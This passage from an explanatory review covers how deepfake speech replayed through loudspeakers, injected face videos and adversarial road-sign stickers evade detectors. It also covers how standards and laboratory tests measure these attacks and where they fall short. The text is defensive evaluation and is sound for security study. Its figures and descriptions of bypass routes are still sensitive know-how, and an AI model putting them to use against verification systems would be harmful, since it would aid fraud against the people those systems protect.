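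### Noise, echo and lost traces

When a loudspeaker plays a clip x, the microphone records approximately

y(t) = Σₖ h(k) · x(t − k) + n(t).

Here n is background noise, and h is the room impulse response, which describes how the loudspeaker, room and microphone together respond to a very short click. The sum combines delayed and weakened copies of the clip, so it smears each moment of speech over the moments that follow, whereas noise is only added to the signal.

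To separate the two effects, Müller and colleagues added noise to the original files without replaying them. The speech was about 32 to 10,000 times as powerful as the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 to 40 decibels). Accuracy on the four kinds of fake changed by −2.3 to +3.1 percentage points, whereas replay had lowered it by 29 to 42 points. They concluded that noise was not the main cause of the drop and that replay removes traces the detector relies on.

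The experiment rules out only fairly mild noise as an explanation. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of similar design with louder noise, at a tenth of the power of the speech. Without any loudspeaker, its equal error rate rose from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent, then fell to 2.55 per cent after training that included noise. So in a loud room, noise could account for a good part of the loss of accuracy.

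*Room Impulse Responses help attackers to evade Deep Fake Detection* (2024) used software to add reverberation to fakes from ASVspoof 2021, and detection got worse. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) played one synthetic clip through two loudspeakers and found that each weakened the frequencies above 4 kHz in a different way. These findings fit the idea that replay removes traces, but they do not prove it. Replay could also add something that a detector has learned to associate with genuine recordings, such as room echo, and the accuracy figures would look the same.

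In ReplayDF, the equipment that hid fakes best also tended to produce the worst sound, and a poor recording might make a listener suspicious or fail to match the customer's voice. The link was only moderate. Detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.42 with listeners' ratings of sound quality and 0.51 with an automatic measure, so quality accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

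### Training detectors on replayed speech

Müller and colleagues measured the impulse response of each of their set-ups and applied these responses to the training clips in software, so that the detector learned from speech that sounded roughly as if it had been played in those rooms. Its equal error rate fell from 18.2 to about 11 per cent on ReplayDF and from 4.7 to 2.2 per cent on the original files.

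The 11 per cent is probably optimistic, because the training acoustics came from the same rooms and equipment as the test. A real defender does not know which loudspeaker an attacker will use. But the formula only approximates replay (it leaves out loudspeaker distortion, for example), and training on real replayed speech might work better.

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on speech that had actually been replayed through a loudspeaker. The EchoFake dataset contains direct and replayed recordings of both genuine and synthetic speech, and its training recordings cover 16 combinations of equipment, room and distance. Their best detector had an equal error rate of 0.27 per cent in those conditions, but 11.86 per cent with new speakers, additional speech generators, new equipment and a new room.

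That result is not comparable with the 11 per cent on ReplayDF, because ReplayDF labels replayed genuine speech as genuine and EchoFake labels it as an attack. EchoFake's labelling suits a bank, which needs to know that a live customer is speaking and so should reject a recording of the customer. ReplayDF's labelling suits a newsroom checking a leaked recording, because the newsroom wants to know whether the person said the words, even if somebody recorded them off a loudspeaker.

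The labels also change which clips are hard to classify. In the new conditions, Zhang and colleagues' detector recognised 97 per cent of the replayed fakes as attacks but only 68 per cent of the replayed genuine speech. The detector can recognise a replayed fake by traces of either the synthesis or the loudspeaker, but replayed genuine speech contains only the loudspeaker's traces.

### Stronger detectors and telephone calls

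In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report the company Neural Defend's tests of its own commercial detector. On ASVspoof 5, the detector had an equal error rate of 0.14 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the best challenge entry. It was at least 99.69 per cent accurate in every transmission condition, including telephone codecs and Bluetooth. On EchoFake, using ReplayDF's way of labelling, it caught 99.84 per cent of the fakes as files but only 57.62 per cent after replay. Its accuracy on genuine speech fell slightly, from 99.94 to 99.37 per cent.

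This is close to the ReplayDF pattern, but with different recordings, newer speech generators and a much stronger detector. The company would have benefited from a better result, which makes the poor one more credible. Detection was worst, at 38 per cent, for clips re-recorded through wired earbuds.

Loudspeakers also matter in remote attacks. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between fakes fed into a phone call electronically and fakes played through a loudspeaker into the phone. The Microsoft researchers had 80 people act out genuine and fraudulent calls to call-centre agents. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of genuine speech, their best overall system caught 88.2 per cent of the fakes fed in electronically and 76.3 per cent of those played through a loudspeaker. The two kinds of fake came from different calls, so other differences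 between the calls may explain part of the gap. The loss of frequencies above 4 kHz cannot explain it, because the system worked with telephone-quality sound, which lacks those frequencies anyway.

Delgado and colleagues also compared two additions to the training data: fakes they had sent through real phone calls, and a larger set of speech altered by software. The phone-call fakes helped more on the acted calls, while the software-altered speech helped more on the standard datasets. A developer who used a clean test to choose between them would have picked the software-altered speech, which worked less well on the phone.

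Replayed fakes are not always the hardest to detect. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose test included two sets of them. On average, the five best systems caught 83 per cent of the fakes in one set and 87 per cent in the other. They caught 73 per cent of the fakes that were made with BigVGAN, a program that generates speech waveforms, and were not played through a loudspeaker. Three of the five teams had simulated replay in training, which may have helped on the replayed sets. Results for individual systems ranged from 73 to 99 per cent on one of those sets.

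### Testing combinations

Attacks on voice systems have at least two properties that can vary separately: how the speech is made and how it is delivered. The 2019 scenarios changed both at once, so they covered only two of the four combinations:

| How the speech is made | Delivered as a signal | Delivered through a loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded from the real person | In neither scenario | Physical access |
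| Synthesised or converted | Logical access | In neither scenario; later in ReplayDF and EchoFake |

ReplayDF suggests that testers can't work out the two empty cells from the others, which makes the gaps matter more. The detector caught 82.6 per cent of Bark fakes and 82.2 per cent of VITS fakes when they were tested as files, but only 40.7 and 53.4 per cent after replay. A tester who knew the file results and the average effect of replay would still have mispredicted both replay results.

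He and colleagues measured how well detectors work when the speech generator, the audio devices, or both were absent from training. They built a Chinese dataset of about 185,000 replayed fakes, using 22 speech generators and 90 pairs of loudspeaker and recording device. Their detector correctly identified 97 per cent of the replayed fakes when only the generator was new, 83 per cent when only the devices were new, and 74 per cent when both were. A test that varied only the generator would have missed most of the weakness. These figures don't measure false alarms, because the dataset has no genuine speech.

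They also designed the detector around the two properties. It learns two labels for each clip: human or generated, and direct or replayed. One branch is trained to give similar results for direct and replayed human speech, and likewise for generated speech. The other branch learns whether the clip was replayed, using acoustic measurements that are sensitive to loudspeakers. A final classifier combines the branches and assigns the clip to one of the four combinations. A bank and a newsroom could then use the same detector, with the bank rejecting replayed human speech and the newsroom accepting it.

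On EchoFake's new conditions, this design had an equal error rate of 3.05 per cent, against 7.26 per cent for the same model without the additions. It transferred poorly to ReplayDF, where its F1 score for replayed fakes, which combines how many it finds with how often its label is right, was 40 per cent. The best comparison model scored 26 per cent.

Another approach is to check for a living speaker instead of analysing the sound alone. *VoxAnchor* (2026) describes a system that measures throat vibrations with radar. A loudspeaker vibrates with the whole speech signal, but throat vibrations lack most of the high frequencies. In tests with a loudspeaker 25 centimetres away, the system accepted more than 97 per cent of genuine attempts, fewer than 5 per cent of replayed recordings and almost no synthetic speech. It needs a radar sensor pointed at the person speaking, so it could protect a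 door lock but not check a recording or an ordinary phone call.

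## Face verification: attacks shown to the camera and attacks that bypass it

Remote identity checks let people open a bank account or sign up for a government service without visiting an office. The applicant photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or a short video with a phone or laptop. One program compares the face with the portrait on the document. Another, the liveness detector, checks whether a real person is in front of the camera, much as a spoofing detector checks whether a voice is genuine. Some services use only software, while others have a human operator review the recording or conduct the check by video call.

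An impostor can hold something fake up to the camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a screen playing a video. This is a presentation attack. In a data injection attack, the impostor replaces the camera's output with prepared data, so there is no fake object for the camera to film. The prepared data might be a stolen recording of the victim or a deepfake, a video that software has altered to show the victim's face. (Data injection has nothing to do with prompt injection, despite the name.)

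For years, the established tests covered only fakes held up to a camera. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), notes that ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for this field, describes nine points where a biometric system can be attacked but covers only attacks at the sensor. Voice testing developed in the opposite order, starting with synthetic speech in files and adding replay attacks later.

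### Why attackers bypass the camera

In the talk *Injection attack*, Carta (2025), the editor of the CEN specification, described the problem of getting a good deepfake into the system. Playing it on a screen in front of the camera reduces picture quality, and good liveness detectors recognise screens. Feeding the video in directly avoids both problems. If Carta is right, playing a fake face on a screen adds traces that help expose it, whereas playing synthetic speech through a loudspeaker can hide its traces, as the ReplayDF recordings suggested.

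Carta's claim that the best detectors "easily" recognise screens is true of fewer products than it may seem. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* summarises US Department of Homeland Security tests of 18 liveness detectors against presentation attacks. Twelve were passive, meaning they asked nothing of the user, and only one of these met the required limit on missed attacks. It accepted 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users. Three of the six active detectors, which ask the user to do something, met the limit. One of these accepted no attacks but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users. An attacker facing one of the weaker products has little reason to learn injection. The department's three test phases covered face matching, identity documents and presentation attacks, but not injection.

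It is hard to say how common injection has become. Carta cited iProov, which sells face verification, for a 783 per cent increase in 2024, and the market research firm Gartner for a 200 per cent increase in 2023. Carta gave no starting number for either, so the 783 per cent increase could be a rise from 10 attacks to 88 or from 10,000 to 88,300. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* repeats a forecast of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028, which comes from the outlet's own buyer's guide to detection products. Vendors can also count only the injections they notice, so their totals leave out attacks that succeed unseen and rise when detection improves, even if the number of attacks doesn't.

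Public bodies provide better evidence that injection attacks are possible than that they are frequent. CEN lists the French, German and Spanish security agencies and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among those that have identified these attacks as feasible. According to Carta, the French agency has also run a certification scheme since 2021 that requires testers to attempt injection attacks, presentation attacks and document fraud.

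Even rare injection attacks could do a lot of damage because they are easy to repeat. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics told Biometric Update that an attacker who has found a way to feed data into a system can use it again and again, while each mask or photograph has to be held up by a person.

### Why the worst type of attack counts

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), known by its number, 30107-3, sets out how to test a detector against fakes shown to the sensor. Its two main error rates have cumbersome names, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), but simple definitions:

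APCER for one type of attack = attacks of that type accepted as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine attempts rejected as attacks ÷ all genuine attempts.

A "type" here is a group of fakes made in the same way, such as photographs from one kind of printer or videos on a tablet. Testers must report APCER separately for each type, according to *ISO/IEC 30107 Series*, an unofficial online guide. A companion page, *ISO 30107*, adds that the type with the highest APCER determines the product's security level.

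The guide's example is a detector that stops every printed photograph but misses half of the videos played on a screen. Suppose a laboratory tries 900 photographs and 100 screens. The detector misses 50 of the 1,000 attacks, which makes an average of 5 per cent. With 500 of each, it misses 250, and the average is 25 per cent. The detector is the same in both tests. In symbols, an average is

w₁ × APCER₁ + w₂ × APCER₂ + …,

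where each weight w is that type's share of the test. The laboratory chooses the weights in the test, but in use the attacker does, and an attacker who knows about the weakness will use only screens and succeed half the time.

When tests are small, the error rate reported for the worst attack type can be high by chance. If ten types of attack each succeed 5 per cent of the time and a laboratory makes 20 attempts at each, the worst type will show an error rate of 15 per cent or more in about 54 per cent of such tests. Laboratories therefore need to make enough attempts at every type, and buyers need to know how many they made. There may also be worse types of attack that the laboratory did not think to try.

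Some rules use a third measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both the liveness detector and the face matcher. In an example from ID R&D, which sells liveness software, four of 1,000 attacks get past the detector and the matcher accepts three of those, so the IAPAR is 0.3 per cent. Like the tandem cost in the voice challenges, this measure does not count as successes fakes that resemble nobody the system knows. The IAPAR may therefore be low largely because the test fakes were poor likenesses, and a better mask that got past the same weak detector would also fool the matcher.

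The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login products, also uses the IAPAR. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023) records that the group set a limit of 7 per cent in 2020 and split it into two levels, 15 and 7 per cent, in 2021. The group also raised the number of attack types in the middle difficulty class from six to eight. Its later *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) sorts presentation attacks on fingerprints, faces, irises and voices by difficulty. These changes all concern fakes shown to a sensor.

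### Separating the route from the fake

CEN published its specification, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. It covers attacks that replace the biometric sample after capture and before software extracts the features it will compare. It excludes presentation attacks, the strength of cryptographic hardware, and fakes that a system rejects only because of poor image quality. CEN approved it provisionally for three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether it could become a full European Standard, so that consultation is due about now.

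The specification distinguishes the injection method, which is how the attacker gets data into the system, from the injection instrument, which is the fake itself. Each attack type combines a method with an instrument, much as the grid for synthetic speech combines how a fake is made with how it is delivered. Carta sorts the methods into two families: the attacker either supplies something that the system treats as a camera, or leaves the real camera running and replaces its images before they reach the next program. The fake may be an unaltered recording of the victim, a recording with a swapped or animated face, or an entirely artificial person.

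Defences divide the same way. Some check the device and connection, for example to see whether the "camera" is really software or whether someone has tampered with the phone's operating system. Others check the content for visual flaws or ask the user to do something unpredictable, such as turning their head left, then right.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard based on the European one, explains that if a system chooses unpredictably from more than a hundred sequences of requests, an attacker cannot easily prepare a polished video for each. The attacker has to generate the victim's face live, and live deepfakes usually have more flaws. But someone using a live face swap can turn their own head when asked, so the request helps little unless software or a human operator notices those flaws. The draft recommends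 defending against both the injection method and the fake, because an attacker then has to solve two separate problems.

### How laboratories test for injection

An evaluation starts with a document called the security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and its defences. The laboratory then tries to get any fake data into the system, starting with the simplest. If that works, it tries more convincing fakes. An attack that succeeds once reveals a vulnerability, and one that the laboratory can repeat counts as exploitable. Carta described this procedure, with three levels of difficulty, as part of CEN/TS 18099. The ISO/IEC draft sets these minimums for each level:

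| Level | Kinds of fake | Injection methods | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None, only a statement of conformity | None, only a statement of conformity | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | 10 | 2 | 25 days |
| High | 15 | 3 | 30 days |

The working time includes writing the security target, making the fakes and preparing the report. Ten kinds of fake and two methods make 20 combinations, but the draft requires only ten at the Substantial level, so a laboratory can leave half of them untested.

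The laboratory also runs at least 300 genuine transactions, because otherwise a product could pass by rejecting everyone. The draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15 per cent of genuine users.

Whether a successful attack fails the product depends on how difficult the attack was. The laboratory rates difficulty by giving points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's biometric data, and human supervision. It scores each factor twice, once for developing the attack and once for repeating it. For example, an attack might take an expert 20 working days and some restricted information to develop, which scores 6 points for time, 5 for expertise and 2 for information. If a moderately skilled person can then repeat it in less than a day, that adds 3 points for time and 2 for expertise. The total of 18 falls in the "Basic" band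 of 10 to 19, so a product under evaluation at the Substantial level fails.

Suppose the attack also requires specially made equipment (10 more points), samples that the attacker can collect only through contact with the victim (8) and getting past an operator who watches remotely (5). The total rises to 41, which is in the "High" band. A product evaluated at the Substantial level would pass even though this attack had fooled it, and the laboratory would record the attack as a residual risk. A buyer who reads only the certificate would not learn about it.

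This pass-or-fail approach suits injection in one respect. The test counts a successful attack even if nine other kinds of fake failed, and an attacker needs only one that can be repeated at volume. But a single certificate may not show how hard the laboratory tried. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, a laboratory that tries it 20 times has only a 6 per cent chance of it succeeding at least twice. With 200 attempts, the chance is 91 per cent. The draft leaves the number of attempts largely to the evaluator's experience and the time available.

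Under the draft, a laboratory that cannot get any injection method to work in the allotted time does not need to make fakes. The product can then pass without anyone testing whether it can recognise a deepfake. That verdict is reasonable for the product as it stood, since the attacks did not get in. But if somebody later finds a way around the device checks, the certificate provides no evidence about the remaining defences.

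The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft. ISO set up a joint group of its security and biometrics committees to work on it because injection involves both fields, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. Comments on the first draft closed in June 2025. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. Biometric Update also reports that experts working on the standard are discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would have to try, which would make results easier to compare. A separate proposed standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would cover testing how well biometric systems detect deepfakes.

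### Detecting a virtual camera

Many injection attacks use a virtual camera, which is software that appears to the computer as a webcam but delivers whatever video its user chooses. In *Virtual camera detection* (2025), Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues measured how well a detector can recognise one. They work for Verigram, a vendor of such systems in Kazakhstan.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues' detector identifies virtual cameras by how they respond to changes in settings, without analyzing the picture. While the user is on the web page, the page sends the camera several requests to change its picture height or frame rate, sometimes to odd values. It records the requested settings, the settings the browser reports, what the camera delivers and how long the change takes. A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual camera makes the change in software.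 In one pair of sessions with the same operating system and browser, the real camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one on four of six requests, but only slightly longer on the other two. Cameras, browsers and operating systems vary so much that no single measurement is reliable, so the researchers trained models on all of them together.

They had data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and set aside a fifth for testing. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

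| Virtual cameras accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The most lenient setting rejects about one genuine user in seven, though Kurmankhojayev and colleagues call it balanced, with good usability. If one session in a thousand were an attack, the detector would reject roughly 160 genuine users for every attack it stopped. The strictest setting is unusable, and its error rate is imprecise because the test data contained only about 560 attacks, and 0.1 per cent of them is less than one attack.

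The APCER in this study is an average over all the virtual cameras, which hides the differences that reporting by attack type is meant to reveal. The most common program the researchers identified accounted for 251 of the 2,812 attacks, or 9 per cent. A detector could therefore miss every attack made with that program and still have an average APCER of 10 per cent. Nothing in the results suggests this happened, but the average cannot rule it out. The researchers could not identify the software in 2,078 of the attack sessions, so a complete breakdown by program would be impossible.

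The data may also have given the models a shortcut. Of the 234 sessions on Linux computers, 225 were attacks, while 20,819 of the 21,742 sessions on Android phones with the Chrome browser were genuine. Because a camera's responses depend partly on the operating system and browser, a model could score well by recognising Linux computers, much as voice detectors learned to rely on silence. Honest Linux users would then have trouble proving their identity. Testing the detector separately on each platform, with enough genuine and attack sessions on each, would show whether it had learned this shortcut.

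Kurmankhojayev and colleagues intend the camera check as one layer among several and suggest a lenient setting, with a liveness detector to catch what it misses. In a hypothetical example, the liveness detector also misses 10 per cent of injected videos and rejects 5 per cent of genuine users. If the two err independently, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both, but together they reject about 19 per cent of genuine users. An attacker who can retry could succeed more than 1 per cent of the time by first finding a method that the camera check misses, then a fake that the liveness detector misses.

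The study covers only virtual camera software, not attacks that overwrite the video from a real camera or take over a customer's session. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also falsify the camera's responses, but think this would take more expertise and effort than it was worth. They did not test that assumption, and it would be weaker if someone automated the work and sold it to others.

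### What the rules require

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) apply to services that verify people's identities, including those that federal agencies use. For remote checks, the guidelines require an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7 per cent in tests that conform to ISO/IEC 30107-3.

The guidelines list measures against injection but set no maximum error rate. Providers must take technical steps to increase confidence that a picture comes from a genuine sensor, such as checking for virtual cameras or tampered devices. They must send data only over authenticated, protected connections and analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. In video calls, staff must make random requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face. Providers must also test their image-analysis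 software on available fakes and genuine media, and give the organisations that rely on them the resulting miss rates on request. A provider whose software missed half of the forged videos could meet this testing requirement as long as it documented the result.

NIST notes that liveness detection offers some protection against injection, because the injected video still has to look like a live person, but considers it insufficient. A good result in a presentation attack test is therefore weak evidence that a system resists injection. The test measures how well the detector catches masks, prints and screens, and an injected deepfake may have none of the flaws that make those detectable.

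European rules are moving towards mandatory tests for both kinds of attack. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that qualified trust service providers, companies recognised under EU law to issue things like legally binding electronic signatures, face a testing deadline at the end of 2026. The required tests cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of the face matcher.

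Vendors have begun to obtain these certifications. Liang (2026) reported in *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards* that ShareID was certified under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and CEN/TS 18099. Burt (2026) described in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* a product that stopped every injection attack in a laboratory assessment. That result applies to the methods and fakes the laboratory tried, and a buyer would want to know how many it tried and how long it spent on them.

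A more direct remedy is for each camera to sign its pictures cryptographically, so that the service can check where they came from. The experts who spoke to Biometric Update consider this technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many consumer cameras lack this protection. NIST recommends authenticating the sensor or the device but does not require it.

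## Road signs: when the real channel weakens the attack

In the voice and face cases, attackers mostly gained from routes that the tests had left out. But in research on road signs, many attacks that worked on stored pictures failed when viewed through a camera. A developer who relied on the stored pictures would have overestimated the danger.

These attacks use adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Random noise rarely has this effect, even when it is much stronger. The simplest recipe for an image is

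x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where x is the original image, y its correct label and J the model's error. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the error. The attacker then shifts every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the harmful direction. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and at an ε of 16 or less people see faint noise, if they see anything.

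The recipe relies on exact pixel values, which nobody controls on a street. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the obstacles an attacker faces. Distance and angle change how much detail of a sign reaches the camera, and light and weather change its appearance. Printers reproduce some colours badly, and a camera may not register very faint changes. The attacker can alter the sign but not the scenery behind it.

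### Photographs of adversarial images

Earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed data directly into the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested attacks that reached the model through a camera instead. They printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them to Inception v3, a standard image classifier. They compared three ways of making the images: the one-step recipe above, a version that repeats it in many small steps, and a version that steps towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

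Their measure was the destruction rate, the share of attacks that worked on the stored image but failed on the photograph. In the notation used earlier, these are the attacks with F(a) = 1 and F(T(a)) = 0. The results at ε = 16, for randomly chosen images, were:

| Method | Stored images still classified correctly | Photographs classified correctly | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
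| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The third method looked by far the most dangerous on stored images but did the least damage on photographs, since the classifier recognised only about 71 per cent of the photographed originals anyway. The order of the three methods in the clean test was therefore reversed on photographs. Kurakin and colleagues think the repeated methods make finer changes, which printing and photography destroy more easily. When they picked only images on which the attack had fooled the classifier with high confidence, the third method's destruction rate rose to 87.5 per cent.

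They also made simple changes to the images in software. Changing the brightness or contrast did little harm to the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90 per cent of those made in many steps. Their photographs were an easy test for the attacks, taken indoors with the camera pointing almost straight at the page. But they had done nothing to prepare the images for the camera, so they regarded their success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker who did could achieve.

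### The moving camera

A car's camera captures a sign many times, from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this makes adversarial patterns on signs a minor threat. A pattern might make the car misread the sign at one distance, but the car would read it correctly in most other frames, so a majority vote across frames would give the correct reading.

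They printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO found 65 per cent of the ordinary signs and 29 per cent of those altered in many small steps. At 1.5 metres, it found 28 and 27 per cent, so the alteration made almost no difference. They also fixed printed signs to a real signpost and drove towards it. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest.

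The evidence for the longer distance is weaker than it looks, because YOLO missed 72 per cent of the ordinary signs there, leaving few detections for an attack to prevent. Greater distance did not always weaken the attack, either. Lu and colleagues used the one-step recipe to design signs against a separate sign classifier, then showed the printed signs to YOLO. It recognised 47 per cent of them at 0.5 metres but only 7 per cent at 1.5 metres, compared with 67 and 30 per cent of the ordinary signs. Designing against the classifier had produced a coarser pattern, which was more visible from further away. An attacker could presumably choose a pattern to suit the distance, and Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether one pattern could work from most viewpoints.

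### Attacks built for many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a way to do it. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, includes the channel in the calculation. The attacker lists the changes the image may undergo, such as rotation, rescaling, noise and different lighting, and treats them as a probability distribution T. The attacker then looks for the image x′ that maximises

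average over t drawn from T of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

The first term rewards images that, once the change t is applied, the model mislabels as the attacker wants. The second penalizes visible alteration, where d measures how different the two images look and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives the penalty.

Suppose that a sign can appear at three equally likely distances, and an attacker is choosing between a fine pattern and a coarse one. The table gives an invented probability that each fools the model:

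| Pattern | Near | Middle | Far | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −2.08 |
| Coarse | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.52 |

The fine pattern does better in a test at close range, but the coarse one does better on average. If the visible difference d is 1 for the fine pattern and 4 for the coarse one, then with λ = 0.1 the totals are −2.18 and −0.92, and the coarse pattern still scores higher. With λ = 0.6 they are −2.68 and −2.92, so an attacker who puts this much weight on subtlety ends up with a pattern that works only from nearby. In practice, the attacker builds a pattern step by step instead of comparing finished ones. A program draws a batch of random changes, finds the small adjustment to x′ that would help most on average across the batch, applies it and repeats.

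Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 flat images this way and tested each under 1,000 random changes. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4 per cent of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from different sides. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 out of 100 photographs.

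The turtle showed that an attack can survive changes of viewpoint, but it left open whether one would survive a car's approach to a sign. In the calculation for the printed objects, the furthest camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. A car 30 metres from a sign is six times as far away as it is at 5 metres. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of changes generally requires a more visible alteration, and they offer no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen range.

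Eykholt and colleagues designed an alteration to real signs that would work on average across photographs taken at different distances and angles, and across changes made in software. They confined it to the surface of the sign and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. This produced black and white stickers resembling graffiti. From 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, their classifier always read the stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. From a car moving at up to 20 mph, it did so in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames. They concluded that nobody should count on physical noise as a defence.

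But Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each sign by hand before giving it to a classifier, which labels a picture that already consists mostly of one sign. A car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in the scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster RCNN, on the same images and videos. Both found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, and that a detector never frames a sign so precisely.

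Cropping is probably only part of the explanation. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images at random instead, the classifier still misread the sign in about 90 per cent of cases, and in 70 per cent it gave the label the attack was designed to produce. The stickers had also been designed to fool a different model from either of the two detectors, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the missing cropping stage from the effect of changing the model.

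Three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, soon made three patterns that reliably fooled the detector Faster RCNN when software pasted them into driving videos (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). Two of them worked only occasionally when printed and stuck on a real sign. The third and most extreme was more effective, though the sign's poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) found that the original sticker patterns were not enough to fool detectors. The extended method could hide a stop sign or make a detector see one that did not exist. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled a detector with printed signs, but a person would probably notice its large changes while still recognising a stop sign.

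### Signs in front of commercial cars

Almost all of this work used models that researchers had trained or downloaded. Ningfei Wang's group at the University of California, Irvine, tested the attacks on cars already on the market in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. They don't reveal which results belong to which car.

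Wang's group tested hiding attacks, which aim to stop the car from noticing a sign. They chose three published methods that had already worked, when printed, against models they weren't designed for. None had public code, so the group rebuilt them and got success rates close to or above the published ones. They made a version of each attack with each of two public detectors, which stood in for the cars' unknown software. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so the six attacks and five pairs of car and sign gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

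Two of the 30 combinations worked on every run, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 failed on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, never worked, while one of the two successes came from a method with a published rate of 18.9 per cent. The main difference from the original tests was the target, which was a complete commercial product instead of a research model. The original tests had also used printed signs, so printing cannot explain the drop.

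Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works 30 per cent of the time, because it would fail all three in about a third of such tests. More runs would have taken all day, and the light would have changed. The test also checked only what the dashboard displayed, so it does not show how the cars would have steered or braked.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an unseen object within about three seconds.

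Strictly speaking, this memory is not part of the input channel, because it acts after the model has seen the image. But it has a similar effect on a test that scores the model alone. Divide the approach to a sign into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store what it sees, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, while a fake sign has to work in only one:

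chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

Suppose both attacks succeed half the time in each of five independent stretches. The hiding attack has a 3 per cent chance overall because it must succeed in all five, while the fake sign has a 97 per cent chance because it needs to succeed in only one. A score averaged over single images would be 50 per cent for both.

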